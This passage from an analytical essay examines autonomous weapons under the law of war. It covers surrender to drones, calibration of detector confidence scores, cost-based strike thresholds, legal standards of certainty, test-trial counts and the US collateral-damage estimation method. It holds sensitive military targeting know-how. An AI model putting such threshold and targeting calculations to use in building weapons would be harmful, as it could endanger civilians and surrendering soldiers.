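Wood also argues that the duty depends on the information reasonably available. Infantry clearing a trench can hear a wounded man scream, but the pilot of a fast jet cannot, and the law does not expect the same of both. Likewise, a weapon with poor sensors would be unsuitable for some missions without being unlawful in all of them. The comparison with the pilot suits a munition that dives on a gun position from several kilometres away, but not one that hovers over a trench and picks out individual men. If its camera is good enough to select a man by his uniform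 or rifle, it may well be good enough to record his raised hands, and the commander should expect that to count as information reasonably available.

Checking for surrender is also harder when a weapon takes longer to reach its target. Sparrow distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash" from those on a "long leash". On a tight leash, a person observes a few possible targets, can check whether they are surrendering, and launches a weapon that arrives shortly afterwards. On a long leash, nobody has observed the particular people the weapon will find, and Sparrow could not decide whether a low enough risk would make such use acceptable. The length of the delay is not the only difference between the two. Some torpedoes run for up to 40 minutes after a person has observed the ship and fired, and if the ship surrenders during the run, Sparrow regards its destruction as a tragedy but not a crime.

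### Soldiers who are powerless against a machine

Umbrello and Wood, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, argue that some healthy, armed soldiers who have not surrendered may already be *hors de combat* (out of the fight). They start from the ICRC's 1987 commentary on Article 41, which treats a defenceless adversary as *hors de combat* even if he has kept his weapons. Read literally, that would forbid most air strikes, so they replace "defenceless" with "powerless", meaning that a soldier can neither resist his attacker nor harm anyone else on the attacker's side.

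| Case | Whom the enemy can harm | Status, on their view |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks meet riflemen with no heavy weapons or radio | Nobody | Arguably *hors de combat* |
| The same tanks are escorting foot soldiers | The foot soldiers | Lawful targets |
| An autonomous Reaper drone, on its way to another target, passes over an isolated company | Nobody | Arguably *hors de combat* |
| The same drone is protecting Navy SEALs on the ground | The SEALs | Lawful targets |
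| A train is carrying tanks and crews to a distant front | Troops at the front, later | Lawful targets |
| The same train is stranded behind destroyed bridges | Nobody, while the bridges are down | Arguably *hors de combat* |

If this is right, the same riflemen could be lawful targets for a light drone they can shoot down but protected from an armoured robot they cannot damage. Umbrello and Wood therefore conclude that each system may need its own standard and that commanders must be able to change it as the battle changes.

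In a harder case, which combines several of Umbrello and Wood's, an armoured robot enters a trench held by ten riflemen whose bullets cannot damage it. The attacker's infantry is two kilometres behind and will reach the trench in an hour. The riflemen can harm nobody now, as in the case of the tanks alone, but in an hour they could kill the infantry, so they also resemble the crews on the train. Umbrello and Wood do not specify in their theory how far ahead to look. They admit that they have no direct response to the objection that soldiers far from the front remain lawful targets.

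The answer also depends on facts the robot's sensors cannot detect, such as whether the infantry is still coming. If the riflemen fire at the robot, they commit a hostile act, which ends their protection under Article 41 even if their bullets do no damage. The rule would then protect only soldiers who did not shoot at the robot as it advanced on them.

Wood has since moved away from the wider reading. In his 2026 article, he calls the commentary's position "arguably incorrect", because an enemy who is neither detained nor incapacitated can still choose to fight, however hopelessly. This view better fits how armies behave, since they routinely bomb troops who cannot hit back. Even so, a tank crew or a robot that riflemen cannot hurt has no need to shoot first in self-defence, so it has time to demand a surrender and wait for the reply, as Wood's earlier paper pointed out.

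### Surrenders to aircraft, drones and robots

Soldiers have surrendered to unmanned aircraft since at least 1991, when Iraqi troops on Faylaka Island, near Kuwait City, signalled to a low-flying American Pioneer drone that they were giving up. The drone had been assessing damage from the guns of the battleship *Missouri*. Coalition troops then landed and took the Iraqis prisoner.

During the later Iraq war, the crew of an American Apache helicopter reported that two insurgents had got out of their truck and wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised that they could not surrender to an aircraft and were still valid targets, and the crew killed them both. Jasutis and colleagues report that the scholar Adam Roberts called the advice "dogmatic and wrong".

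Under the American law of war manual, an offer of surrender protects people only if accepting it is feasible. Its example is an anti-aircraft crew who raise their hands seconds before a second aircraft attacks. Jasutis and colleagues object that Article 41 contains no such condition and protects soldiers once they have clearly expressed an intention to surrender. They also cite a manual on air warfare under which a unit that cannot escort prisoners to a camp must release them unharmed. The disagreement matters for autonomous weapons because they cannot take anyone into custody. If protection depended on the attacker's ability to do so, an army could avoid the duty to spare people who surrender by sending only machines.

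Ukraine has organised surrender to drones through a project called "I Want to Live". A Russian soldier first contacts a hotline, whose staff record his details and give him a time and place. When the drone arrives, he raises his hands. The operator moves the drone up and down to acknowledge him, then uses it to lead him slowly to Ukrainian troops. If the soldier loses sight of the drone, he waits for another. By 3 January 2023, the project had received more than 4,000 requests to surrender, according to its spokesman, but these did not necessarily all lead to surrenders.

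In this procedure, the difficult judgement comes before the flight. The operator already expects a particular man at a particular place, and the man's raised hands only confirm what he told the hotline. Software could perhaps recognise that signal, but this would be weak evidence that it could recognise an unexpected surrender during an attack.

Unplanned surrenders have needed more improvisation. Near Bakhmut in May 2023, a Russian soldier under drone attack in a trench pleaded by gesturing at the drone's camera. The Ukrainian crew stopped attacking, dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and guided him across the front. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said that Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered to its drones and explosive-carrying ground robots. After one robot struck their dugout and another approached, the soldiers held up a written message saying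 they wanted to give up. Drones then led them to Ukrainian lines.

People controlled the machines in both cases. They understood a plea and a handwritten sign, neither of which is a standard gesture, and found a way to answer. But a human operator does not guarantee mercy. Hinck and colleagues mention a human-controlled drone in the same war that dropped grenades on an apparently injured soldier.

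### People who cannot give the expected signal

Systems that depend on standard signals will make more mistakes with people who cannot perceive or give those signals. A deaf man may not hear a sentry gun's warning, a blind woman cannot follow a drone guiding her to surrender, and someone with a paralysed arm cannot raise both hands. Soldiers also acquire such impairments in battle. A blast can deafen a man seconds before a machine broadcasts an order to lie down.

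Assistive devices could also cause a weapon to misidentify the people who use them. Wood imagines an armed drone that mistakes mops and brooms for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Software with that weakness could also mistake a crutch or a white cane for a weapon. A wheelchair can hide a person's legs and change the outline that pose estimation relies on. The training footage may include few people who use such devices, so developers would have to test separately how well the software recognises them.

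The usual description of the law adds to the problem. Jasutis and colleagues write that people who refuse orders to kneel, lie down or stand still have not submitted and so have not surrendered. A person who cannot hear or carry out an order has not refused it, but sensors record the same lack of response in both cases. A soldier at the scene might notice a hearing aid or try a hand signal. An autonomous weapon should never treat silence or failure to comply as evidence that someone intends to fight.

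### When failure becomes denial of quarter

Article 40 of Additional Protocol I forbids ordering that there shall be no survivors, threatening an adversary with this, or fighting on that basis. An autonomous weapon's failure to recognise one surrender does not breach the article. Soldiers also miss signals of surrender, and combatants generally have no duty to offer the enemy a chance to surrender before attacking.

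The risk of a breach grows with the number of weapons and the time they spend over the same people. The ICRC's concern about swarms, mentioned earlier, can be illustrated with invented figures. Suppose the software fails to recognise 30% of the soldiers who are out of the fight and wrongly spares 5% of the others. The share of strikes that hit protected soldiers then depends on how many of those present are already wounded or surrendering:

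```
 1% out of the fight:  0.01 × 0.30 ÷ (0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.95)  ≈ 0.3%
20% out of the fight:  0.20 × 0.30 ÷ (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.95)  ≈ 7%
80% out of the fight:  0.80 × 0.30 ÷ (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.95)  ≈ 56%
```

The first munitions in an attack mostly reach soldiers who are still fighting. Later munitions mostly reach people wounded by the earlier ones, and more than half of these later strikes would be unlawful if a person made them knowingly. This happens even though the software is equally accurate throughout, so a test against healthy, active soldiers would be misleading about the end of an attack.

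Lawyers may still ask whether the commander intended this result. Sparrow points out that a commander might sincerely wish his weapon were better at recognising surrender. That wish could excuse him if the rule forbids only the deliberate refusal of quarter. If the rule also requires armies to preserve the opportunity to surrender, he breaches it by sending a weapon that he knows will remove that opportunity. The treaty gives some support to the broader reading because it bans conducting hostilities "on the basis" of no survivors, which concerns how a force fights as well as what its commander orders.

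Wood, who defends autonomous weapons on most points, accepts that a system which guaranteed the death of every enemy soldier would be impermissible. He thinks all autonomous weapons arguably need at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are *hors de combat*, unless they are used in a way that makes it unnecessary. His example is a single strike, after which no weapon remains to kill the wounded. By that test, one munition aimed at a bunker may be acceptable, but fifty of them circling a trench line for an hour would not be.

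### Holding fire, referring, or leaving people out

A weapon that holds fire whenever a person's status is ambiguous protects people whose signals it partly recognises, but enemy soldiers would soon learn to raise their hands when it appeared and resume fighting when it left. Sparrow adds that soldiers who surrendered sincerely may be entitled to take up arms again after a reasonable time if no troops are near enough to take them prisoner. Their enemies might then treat every surrender to a machine as a trick, which would be disastrous for soldiers who later surrendered sincerely. While the soldiers' hands are raised, the attacker loses some flying time but keeps the enemy from firing, which has military value.

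If a weapon refers doubtful cases to a person, that person can interpret a handwritten sign or call a hotline. But as Sparrow observes, the weapon will not refer a surrendering man if its software confidently classifies him as a fighter. Referring every strike on a person would include such cases, but the weapon would then no longer be autonomous when used against people.

Sparrow also considers electronic beacons that soldiers could switch on to surrender. These might work for ships and armoured vehicles, but militias are unlikely to carry them. Anyone whose beacon was lost or broken could not surrender to a machine unless it also recognised ordinary surrender signals.

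The remaining default is to exclude people as targets altogether, as the ICRC proposes. This does not depend on software detecting its own uncertainty, and it removes the incentive to fake surrender to a machine. It also rules out more lawful strikes than the other defaults. But few published tests cover wounded and surrendering people in combat conditions, so excluding people is easier to justify than relying on detection, at least for weapons that search an area for any length of time.

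A weapon that is barred from targeting people but may attack tanks can still kill a crew who have decided to surrender. Surrender is easier to recognise with tanks, because a reversed turret, open hatches and men standing on the hull are large, distinctive signs, and Sparrow thinks machines might plausibly learn them. The weapon could hold fire on any tank that shows one of these signs. But it would have no sign to detect if the crew were still inside with the hatches shut, too badly hurt to climb out.

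## Confidence thresholds: what the score means and where to set the line

A weapon that has ruled out excluded people and places still has to establish that the object in view is a lawful target. It compares a confidence score, the number the recognition software gives its own classification, with a minimum that somebody set before launch. In the earlier example, the munition struck a truck that scored 0.97 against a minimum of 0.95. When the software gives a score of 0.97, it may be right much less often than 97 times in 100.

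### How software produces a score

A neural network that classifies images first calculates one raw number for each class it has learned, with larger numbers for closer matches. A final step turns these into scores between 0 and 1. The usual method, called softmax, raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number and divides each result by the total. Here is an invented vehicle that the software compares with three classes:

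```
                  raw number    score    score if the raw numbers double
military truck        4         0.936    0.997
civilian truck        1         0.047    0.002
bus                   0         0.017    0.000
```

Doubling the raw numbers raises the top score from 0.936 to 0.997 but changes none of the software's classifications, because the numbers stay in the same order. The calculation does not tie either score to how often the software is right. Training also tends to push scores too high, because it keeps raising the score of the correct class on the training images even after the network classifies nearly all of them correctly.

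Softmax scores always add up to 1, so the software must divide that total among the classes it knows. If those are military truck, civilian truck and bus, a combine harvester must be labelled as one of them, and that label could get a high score simply because the harvester looks even less like the other two. Many detectors avoid this by scoring each class separately. Even so, *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in new surroundings, reports that most current methods for adapting them have no "unknown" class and force unfamiliar objects into familiar classes.

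### Measuring and correcting calibration

Calibration is the match between scores and real accuracy. To measure it, engineers run the detector on labelled test images, group its detections by score, and compare the average score in each group with the share that are correct. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) describes this procedure, and notes that some researchers also group detections by their size and position in the image. That would matter for a weapon, since a distant truck fills only a few pixels. With invented results for 1,000 detections, the comparison looks like this:

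| Scores | Detections | Average score | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 55% | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 70% | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.96 | 86% | 0.10 |

The average gap, weighted by the number of detections in each group, is 0.09. Researchers call this the detection expected calibration error. In the top group, an average score of 0.96 implies about 20 mistakes in 500 detections, but the detector made 70.

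This measure leaves out every object the detector missed, because a missed object has no score, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) shows that, because of this omission, picking the threshold with the lowest calibration error leads to one near 1.0, where the detector discards almost all its detections and is right about the few that remain. A detector can also be well calibrated without being useful. If 2% of the vehicles in an area are military, software that gives every vehicle a 0.02 probability of being military is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell military vehicles from civilian ones.

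Engineers usually correct scores after training. Temperature scaling divides all the raw numbers by one constant, chosen so that scores match accuracy on a labelled sample. Dividing the numbers in the truck example by 2 lowers the top score from 0.936 to 0.736. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable parameters, and isotonic regression fits a curve that rises in steps. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) found that such corrections reduced overconfidence in detectors that locate road users in three dimensions.

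A correction may work only for the cases that engineers fitted it to. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) corrected two standard detectors' confidence scores for whether a patch of an image was empty. For patches of one size, Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 0.99 to 0.002, and temperature scaling cut it to 0.54. When the researchers applied the corrections to patches of other sizes, the error returned to roughly its original level.

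### New conditions and deliberate deception

A detector's confidence scores often become poorly calibrated in conditions unlike its training data. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, the scores may become too high or too low, and the error can differ between classes, object sizes and parts of the image. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) traces some confident mistakes to the network's reliance on meaningless patterns in image noise.

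Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, looked for the highest confidence threshold at which YOLOv8x, a widely used detector, would miss no more than 20% of the objects in street scenes. With a threshold set on clear days, the detector missed 28 to 36% at night. Setting new thresholds for night images brought the misses back to 20%, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. In a separate set of bad-weather photographs, with one threshold for all conditions, the detector missed 25% of the objects in fog.

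A false alarm is the worse error for an autonomous weapon, because it may kill somebody, whereas missing a tank loses a strike. For a car, the worse error is missing a pedestrian. A commander whose munitions kept returning from night missions without attacking might be tempted to lower the threshold, and the driving results suggest how many false matches that could allow. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of weather would also require the weapon to identify the weather, and Taylor and colleagues' software could not reliably identify fog from camera images alone.

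A commander cannot assume that unfamiliar surroundings will mostly cause a weapon to miss targets rather than make false detections. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Oksuz and colleagues in which a detector trained on one set of street images missed 58% of the objects in another set, while only 13% of its detections were wrong. That pattern would be fairly safe in a weapon, but on one flight the weed detector described earlier produced mostly false detections.

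Recalibrating for new conditions normally requires labelled examples from those conditions. An army could collect these on its own training grounds, but on enemy territory it often cannot find out what each vehicle was. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) proposes estimating the software's accuracy on the new, unlabelled images and correcting the scores to match, so the quality of the correction depends on the accuracy of that estimate. Recalibration also does not change the classifications. In another experiment that Taylor and colleagues cite, recalibration nearly halved the calibration error in foggy scenes, but the detector still located objects less accurately than in clear ones.

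An enemy can create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, lists two such hazards: adversarial attacks, which alter what the sensor receives to make the software misclassify it, and data poisoning, which corrupts the examples the software learns from. Decoys and camouflage are older methods with the same aim. Calibration offers little protection because it describes average performance on a sample of ordinary cases, while an enemy looks for exceptions to exploit. If an enemy finds a disguise that gives a civilian bus a score of 0.99 as a troop carrier, the weapon may make the same mistake every time that disguise is used.

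### When lawful targets are rare

Even with accurate software, many matches can be false if there are few real targets. Suppose a munition searches an area with 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military. At its ordinary setting, it detects 95% of the military vehicles and mistakenly matches 1% of the civilian ones. It matches 19 military vehicles and about 10 civilian ones, so only 66% of its matches are correct. The table compares this with a stricter setting, and with an area with only two military vehicles.

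| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Military vehicles in 1,000 | Correct matches | False matches | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 20 | 19 | 9.8 | 66% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 1.0 | 94% |
| 95% | 1% | 2 | 1.9 | 10.0 | 16% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 62% |

With 20 targets, the stricter setting finds three fewer of them and makes about nine fewer false matches, a trade most commanders would probably accept. With two targets, more than a third of the stricter setting's matches are wrong, although the software is as accurate as before. As in the earlier example of wounded soldiers, the proportion can change during a single operation. Once the first munitions have destroyed 18 of the 20 military vehicles, later ones search an area with only two.

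The same effect spoils a score that was well calibrated in testing. Test sets often contain many military vehicles, since engineers want to see how well the software finds them. If half the vehicles in the test were military, a calibrated score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that a vehicle is military. In an area where 2% are military, the prior odds are 2 to 98 rather than 1 to 1, and the calculation becomes:

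```
odds         = 19 × (0.02 ÷ 0.98)  ≈ 0.39
probability  = 0.39 ÷ 1.39         ≈ 28%
```

Engineers can build this correction into the software, but someone has to estimate how many of the vehicles in the area are military, and that estimate comes from intelligence rather than from the camera.

A system can also have high overall accuracy but perform poorly on one class of object. In Articles of War's *Future of Warfare and Law Series* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, describes a hypothetical drone that recognises armoured vehicles with 99% accuracy but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. In an area with 10 armoured vehicles and 20 school buses, about one strike in six would hit a bus.

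Trumbull suggests flying the drone at night, when school buses are unlikely to be carrying children, keeping it at least 500 feet from schools, where the buses are probably parked, and loading a smaller warhead in towns. The first two measures reduce how often the drone encounters an occupied bus, without changing the software. This is a sound approach because a commander can control the time and place of a mission more easily than an error rate. However, an empty bus is still a civilian object, and both measures depend on ordinary routines. A town under attack may well use its school buses to evacuate people at night.

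### Setting the line by the cost of each error

Once there is a reliable probability, the threshold can be based on the loss each mistake would cause. Let *p* be the probability that the candidate is a lawful target, *B* the loss from sparing a lawful target, and *C* the loss from striking something that is not one.

```
expected loss from striking      = (1 − p) × C
expected loss from holding fire  = p × B

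strike only if (1 − p) × C < p × B,  that is, if p > C ÷ (B + C)
```

If a wrong strike is 19 times as bad as a missed enemy truck, the threshold is 19 ÷ 20, or 0.95. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99. Anyone who sets a threshold of 0.95 is in effect treating one wrong strike as equal to 19 missed trucks, even if they haven't thought about it that way.

Taylor and colleagues use the same rule for cars. The user decides how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed object, and the software keeps a detection if its probability is at least 1 ÷ (1 + that number). Accepting ten false alarms to avoid one miss gives a threshold of about 0.09. A detector tuned for road safety is therefore set for nearly the opposite purpose to a weapon's, and an army that bought one would need to choose a new threshold.

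There is often a third option, which is to refer the case to a person. Let *R* be the cost of a referral, including the operator's time and the chance that the target escapes while the weapon waits. If the person always decides correctly, referral is the best choice whenever *R* is smaller than both of the expected losses above. That produces a middle band:

```
hold fire  if p < R ÷ B
refer      if p lies between R ÷ B and 1 − R ÷ C
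strike     if p > 1 − R ÷ C
```

With *B* at 1, *C* at 19 and *R* at 0.2, the weapon holds fire below 0.20, strikes above about 0.99 and refers everything in between to a person. The truck that scored 0.97 would now be referred, if its score was well calibrated. The sequence of checks set out at the start refers every case below the minimum score, so adding a lower limit would spare operators the cases least likely to be valid targets. People also make mistakes, especially when they are overworked or inclined to trust the machine, and *R* should include the expected loss from those mistakes. The range of scores referred to a person narrows as *R* grows, and with these values of *B* and *C* it disappears when *R* reaches 0.95.

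Following this formula strictly is dangerous if the radio link fails, whether through enemy jamming or a fault in the army's own radio. The weapon can then no longer refer targets to a human, so the calculation falls back to the single threshold of 0.95. The weapon would strike without human approval trucks with probabilities between 0.95 and 0.99, which it would have referred a minute earlier. Holding fire when nobody answers prevents this, but the army forgoes some lawful strikes.

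The formula does not supply the values of *B* and *C*. A commander who badly wants a target has reason to set *B* high, and the civilians who would bear the consequences of a mistake have no say in *C*. Blanchard and colleagues argue that a forum that includes the different groups affected should deliberate and set the level of tolerable risk, although they admit that such a community is hard to define internationally. They would also ask how strong the knowledge behind each probability is. A 0.95 based on thousands of tests in similar terrain deserves more trust than a 0.95 based on a few dozen tests somewhere else, but a rule that only compares *p* with a threshold does not distinguish between them.

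### Why a threshold cannot replace an exclusion

The main objection to the cost formula is that any finite value of *C* implies that a large enough expected gain would justify attacking civilians. The legal ban on such attacks has no exception for expected gain. Setting *C* to infinity would remove that implication, but the threshold would then be 1 and the weapon would never fire.

Those who favour thresholds can reply that the formula deals with doubt and does not permit attacks on known civilians. If a vehicle is identified with certainty as an ambulance doing its ordinary work, *p* is zero and the formula rules out a strike. Every army that fights accepts some risk of hitting the wrong target, and a threshold makes that risk explicit in a way that a gunner's instinct does not.

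This is a fair defence of using thresholds for trucks and tanks, where the only question is what the object is, but it does not work for a hospital. Suppose the software correctly calculates a 97% probability that gunmen are firing from a hospital's windows. That is above 0.95, so under the formula the weapon strikes. But the law requires a warning first, however certain the software is about the gunmen. For a soldier lying motionless, the software may have a well-calibrated score for "soldier" but no useful score for "unconscious", and a threshold applied to the first score would not test whether the soldier is unconscious. The exclusions should therefore be applied first, and the threshold used only for the candidates that remain.

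### How much certainty the law requires

Additional Protocol I presumes in cases of doubt that a person is a civilian, and it applies a similar presumption to houses, schools and other objects normally used by civilians. The treaty does not specify how much doubt is needed. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, examined the drafting records and found that the delegates debated the rule on persons, rejected several amendments and left the question open. According to the ICRC's commentary, attackers should seek more information even if there is only slight doubt. Sari says many lawyers reject this as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. The positions in national manuals fall between these two.

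| State | Standard in its military manual | What the manual adds |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A person gets the benefit of the doubt only in cases of "substantial doubt" | The rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve the military situation |
| Norway | It must be more likely than not that the target is lawful | Attackers must identify a person again if they lose sight of him |
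| France | "Reasonable certainty" that the target is a valid military objective | Forces establish this when analysing the target and again before engaging it |
| Spain | Reasonable certainty on the information available at the time | Doubt calls for further information |
| United States | A good-faith decision on the available information, even if some doubt remains | Attackers must take feasible precautions to verify the target. Being a man of military age is not enough to justify an attack |

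The U.S. Department of Defense changed its position in July 2023. Its 2015 manual had denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status, but the revised text requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. According to Schmitt in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), the relevant circumstances include the time and resources available, the danger a mistake would pose to civilians, the danger to the attacker's own forces, and the expected military advantage. When it announced the change, the department stressed that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance".

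Only Norway's standard translates directly into a number, since "more likely than not" means a probability above 0.5. A commander who believes there is a 60% chance that a vehicle is military meets that standard, but he would probably fail the French and Spanish ones, because few people would call 60% reasonable certainty. Under the British wording, the result depends on whether a 40% chance of error is "substantial", and most people would say it is, unless his own troops are in danger. Under the American standard, the result depends on the circumstances and on whether he could feasibly have found out more.

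A weapon that was right about only 62% of its matches would also be above Norway's line, even though more than a third of its strikes would hit civilian vehicles. This seems a strange result for a rule meant to protect civilians, and it arises because the standard was written for people judging one case at a time. As Trumbull points out, there is no strict liability for harm to civilians, so a soldier who makes a reasonable mistake has not broken the law. But a commander who releases a hundred munitions with a known error rate of 38% can predict before launch that dozens of them will hit the wrong vehicles. The Norwegian threshold by itself would not stop him, though the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets probably would if a stricter setting, a smaller area or a person's check were available.

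Policy standards are sometimes stricter than the law. In 2013 the United States required "near certainty" about the target for counterterrorism strikes outside active battlefields. Its rules of engagement in Iraq required "positive identification", defined as reasonable certainty. Schmitt and Schauss warn against treating such policies as evidence of a fixed legal threshold. These phrases also have no set numerical values. If an engineer asks two lawyers what number corresponds to reasonable certainty, one may say 0.8 and the other 0.99, and neither could cite a rule that proves the other wrong.

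### The case for a sliding standard

Schmitt and Schauss argue against seeking a single threshold, because an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. For example, they say that attacking an enemy leader whose death would disrupt command during a battle may be justified at a level of doubt that would rule out attacking an ordinary fighter. They observe that armies have always attacked despite some doubt, and that the ICRC's own guidance on civilians who join the fighting takes account of urgency and the harm a mistake would cause. They add that the proportionality rule already requires a similar comparison, between military advantage and civilian harm.

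They express the comparison as a formula, given here in words:

```
value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it
    >  value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it
```

The probability of achieving the effect is the product of three factors: the chance that the identification is right, the chance that the weapon destroys what it hits, and how far that destruction produces the effect the commander wants. The probability of unintended harm is the chance of misidentification multiplied by the chance of destruction. If the chance of destruction is the same in both cases and destroying the target fully achieves the effect, the formula reduces to the cost-based threshold, *p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*). If killing the leader would have only half the hoped-for effect, because a deputy is ready to take over, the formula requires more certainty about the identification.

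Taken literally, the formula could allow a strike on an alarmingly weak identification. With *C* at 19 and an ordinary fighter valued at 1, the threshold is 0.95. A leader worth 57 fighters lowers it to 0.25, which would allow a strike despite a 75% chance that the man was somebody else. Schmitt and Schauss write that treating the formulas as mechanical would "badly distort our intent", call their own ideas tentative, and agree that nobody may attack on mere speculation. These cautions can guide a human commander, who can recognise an absurd result, but a weapon has to apply whatever numbers its programmers gave it.

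Schmitt and Schauss discuss two other American scholars who propose more structured standards. Geoffrey Corn borrows the levels of proof that American law requires for police searches and other intrusions. He asks for reasonable suspicion before an attack on ordinary military personnel and equipment, probable cause for objects that civilians normally use, and a preponderance of the evidence for civilians who have joined the fighting. For unconventional targets away from active hostilities, he wants something close to clear and convincing proof. Adil Haque requires at least a reasonable belief, clearly supported by the evidence, for every attack, and raises the requirement steeply as the target becomes less valuable. He argues that killing an innocent person is morally worse than sparing a dangerous one who may go on to kill.

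Haque's floor is the better model for an autonomous weapon because it lets the required certainty vary but rules out a strike on weak evidence, however high the value of *B*. Schmitt and Schauss object that he imports ideas from outside the law, and their account of existing law may be closer to what states do. But someone programming a weapon has to prevent the extreme results that a sensible officer would catch.

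Sari also considers a fixed threshold misconceived, because the certainty required depends on the circumstances. Yet in his own account of the Harpy, people set its level of certainty before launch, and it is hard to see how else such a weapon could work, since a munition in flight cannot judge how much a radar matters to the battle at that moment. The commander can choose the threshold that the most demanding situation in the search area would require. This rules out some strikes that a more flexible standard would permit, but whenever the weapon fires, its certainty is at least as high as the situation requires. The commander could also set different thresholds for different zones or targets. Sari identifies a further problem if the weapon learns during the mission and adjusts its own threshold, since it might then be changing the legal judgement instead of applying it. Israeli officers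 reportedly used a broadly similar cut-off for people, based on ratings from a system called Lavender.

### How many trials would be enough

A threshold is only as good as the evidence for the error rate behind it, and rare errors take a great many trials to rule out. Suppose an army wants to show that its weapon wrongly matches fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the probability of *n* independent trials without a single error would be 0.999 to the power of *n*. To bring that down to 5%, the army needs:

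```
n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999)  ≈ 3,000 trials
```

About 3,000 error-free trials support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one error occurs, the army needs about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence takes about 30,000 error-free trials.

The requirement is much harder to meet when targets are rare. In the area with two military vehicles among 1,000, 62% of matches were correct at the stricter setting, which had a false alarm rate of 0.1%. For 95% of matches to be correct at the same detection rate, the weapon could wrongly match only about one civilian vehicle in 12,000. Showing that it meets this limit would take roughly 35,000 error-free trials.

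The trials must also be independent. A video of one lorry driving past contains thousands of frames, but the software is likely to make the same mistake in most of them or in none, so the video counts as little more than one trial. Similarly, thirty passes over the same ten vehicles are not 300 independent trials.

The result applies only to the conditions tested. Taylor and colleagues' clear-day threshold failed at night with no change to the software, so an army would need separate evidence for day and night. To get the same assurance for both in clear weather, rain and fog, it would need six sets of 3,000. Simulated images are much cheaper, but they show only how the software performs on simulated images, and Trumbull warns that systems trained on synthetic data may behave differently in a new environment. Trials with ordinary vehicles, however many, would not show how the software responds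 to an enemy trying to deceive it.

A test can correctly estimate the average error rate and still miss a serious fault. Suppose the 3,000 civilian vehicles include 15 school buses, and the software has the weakness Trumbull imagined, mistaking one bus in ten for an armoured vehicle, but makes no other errors. Its overall error rate is 1 in 2,000, which meets the army's target, and there is a 21% chance that it classifies all 15 buses correctly, so that the fault never appears. Testing buses as a separate class takes far fewer trials, since 29 without an error would be enough to rule out a failure rate of one in ten at 95% confidence. But testers would have to think of school buses first, and of everything else on the road that the software might mistake for a target. If engineers later retrain the network to fix the fault with buses, its behaviour towards other vehicles may change too, so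 the earlier trials no longer count as direct evidence for the new version.

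## Collateral-damage limits: estimating civilian harm and capping it

A munition that correctly identifies an enemy truck can still kill a family walking past it. The last check before a strike is therefore a collateral-damage estimate, which forecasts the harm to civilians and civilian objects. If a commander sets a limit on this estimated harm, an autonomous weapon refers any strike above the limit to a person.

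The 2015 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff that governs no-strike lists also describes in detail how American analysts forecast civilian harm. The Pentagon has since revised it, and the trade publication Defense Daily describes the next version as classified.

### The American method, level by level

Analysts work through up to five levels. At each of the first four, they look for homes, schools or other civilian sites within the effects radius around the target. If they find none, the estimate is "low" and they stop. Otherwise they go on to the next level, which usually has a smaller radius but limits the attacking force to a particular weapon or way of using it.

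| Level | What the analyst works with | What a "low" result permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single radius that covers almost every conventional American weapon | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | The largest radius of any guided munition | Guided munitions only |
| 3 | One chosen warhead and fuse | That warhead, or a guided one with a smaller radius |
| 4 | The strength of nearby buildings, assuming that civilians are indoors | That warhead, usually with a fuse that delays the explosion until it is underground or inside the target |
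| 5 | A count of the people likely to be hurt | A strike at times when the count is within the casualty limit |

The process stops at level 1 if nobody has positively identified the target. A target that also serves civilians, such as a power station that supplies both a base and a town, always needs a level 5 count. Analysts treat everyone inside the target as a civilian unless they have better information. They also count people the enemy is using as human shields against their will or without their knowledge.

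The definition of acceptable danger changes at level 4. The earlier levels concern a person standing in the open, who is mainly at risk from fragments. Level 4 concerns the collapse of buildings, and requires the expected structural damage from blast to be below 1%. A delayed fuse buries most of the fragments but throws up debris from the crater, whereas an explosion in the air spares buildings but endangers anyone outdoors. The choice of fuse therefore partly determines which civilians are at risk.

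At level 5, analysts calculate a casualty figure for each affected building:

```
casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000)
             × people per 1,000 square feet
             × casualty factor
```

The number of people comes from a regional table with separate figures for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. The casualty factor is 1 for people outdoors and for buildings within reach of the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 for buildings that only the outer half reaches.

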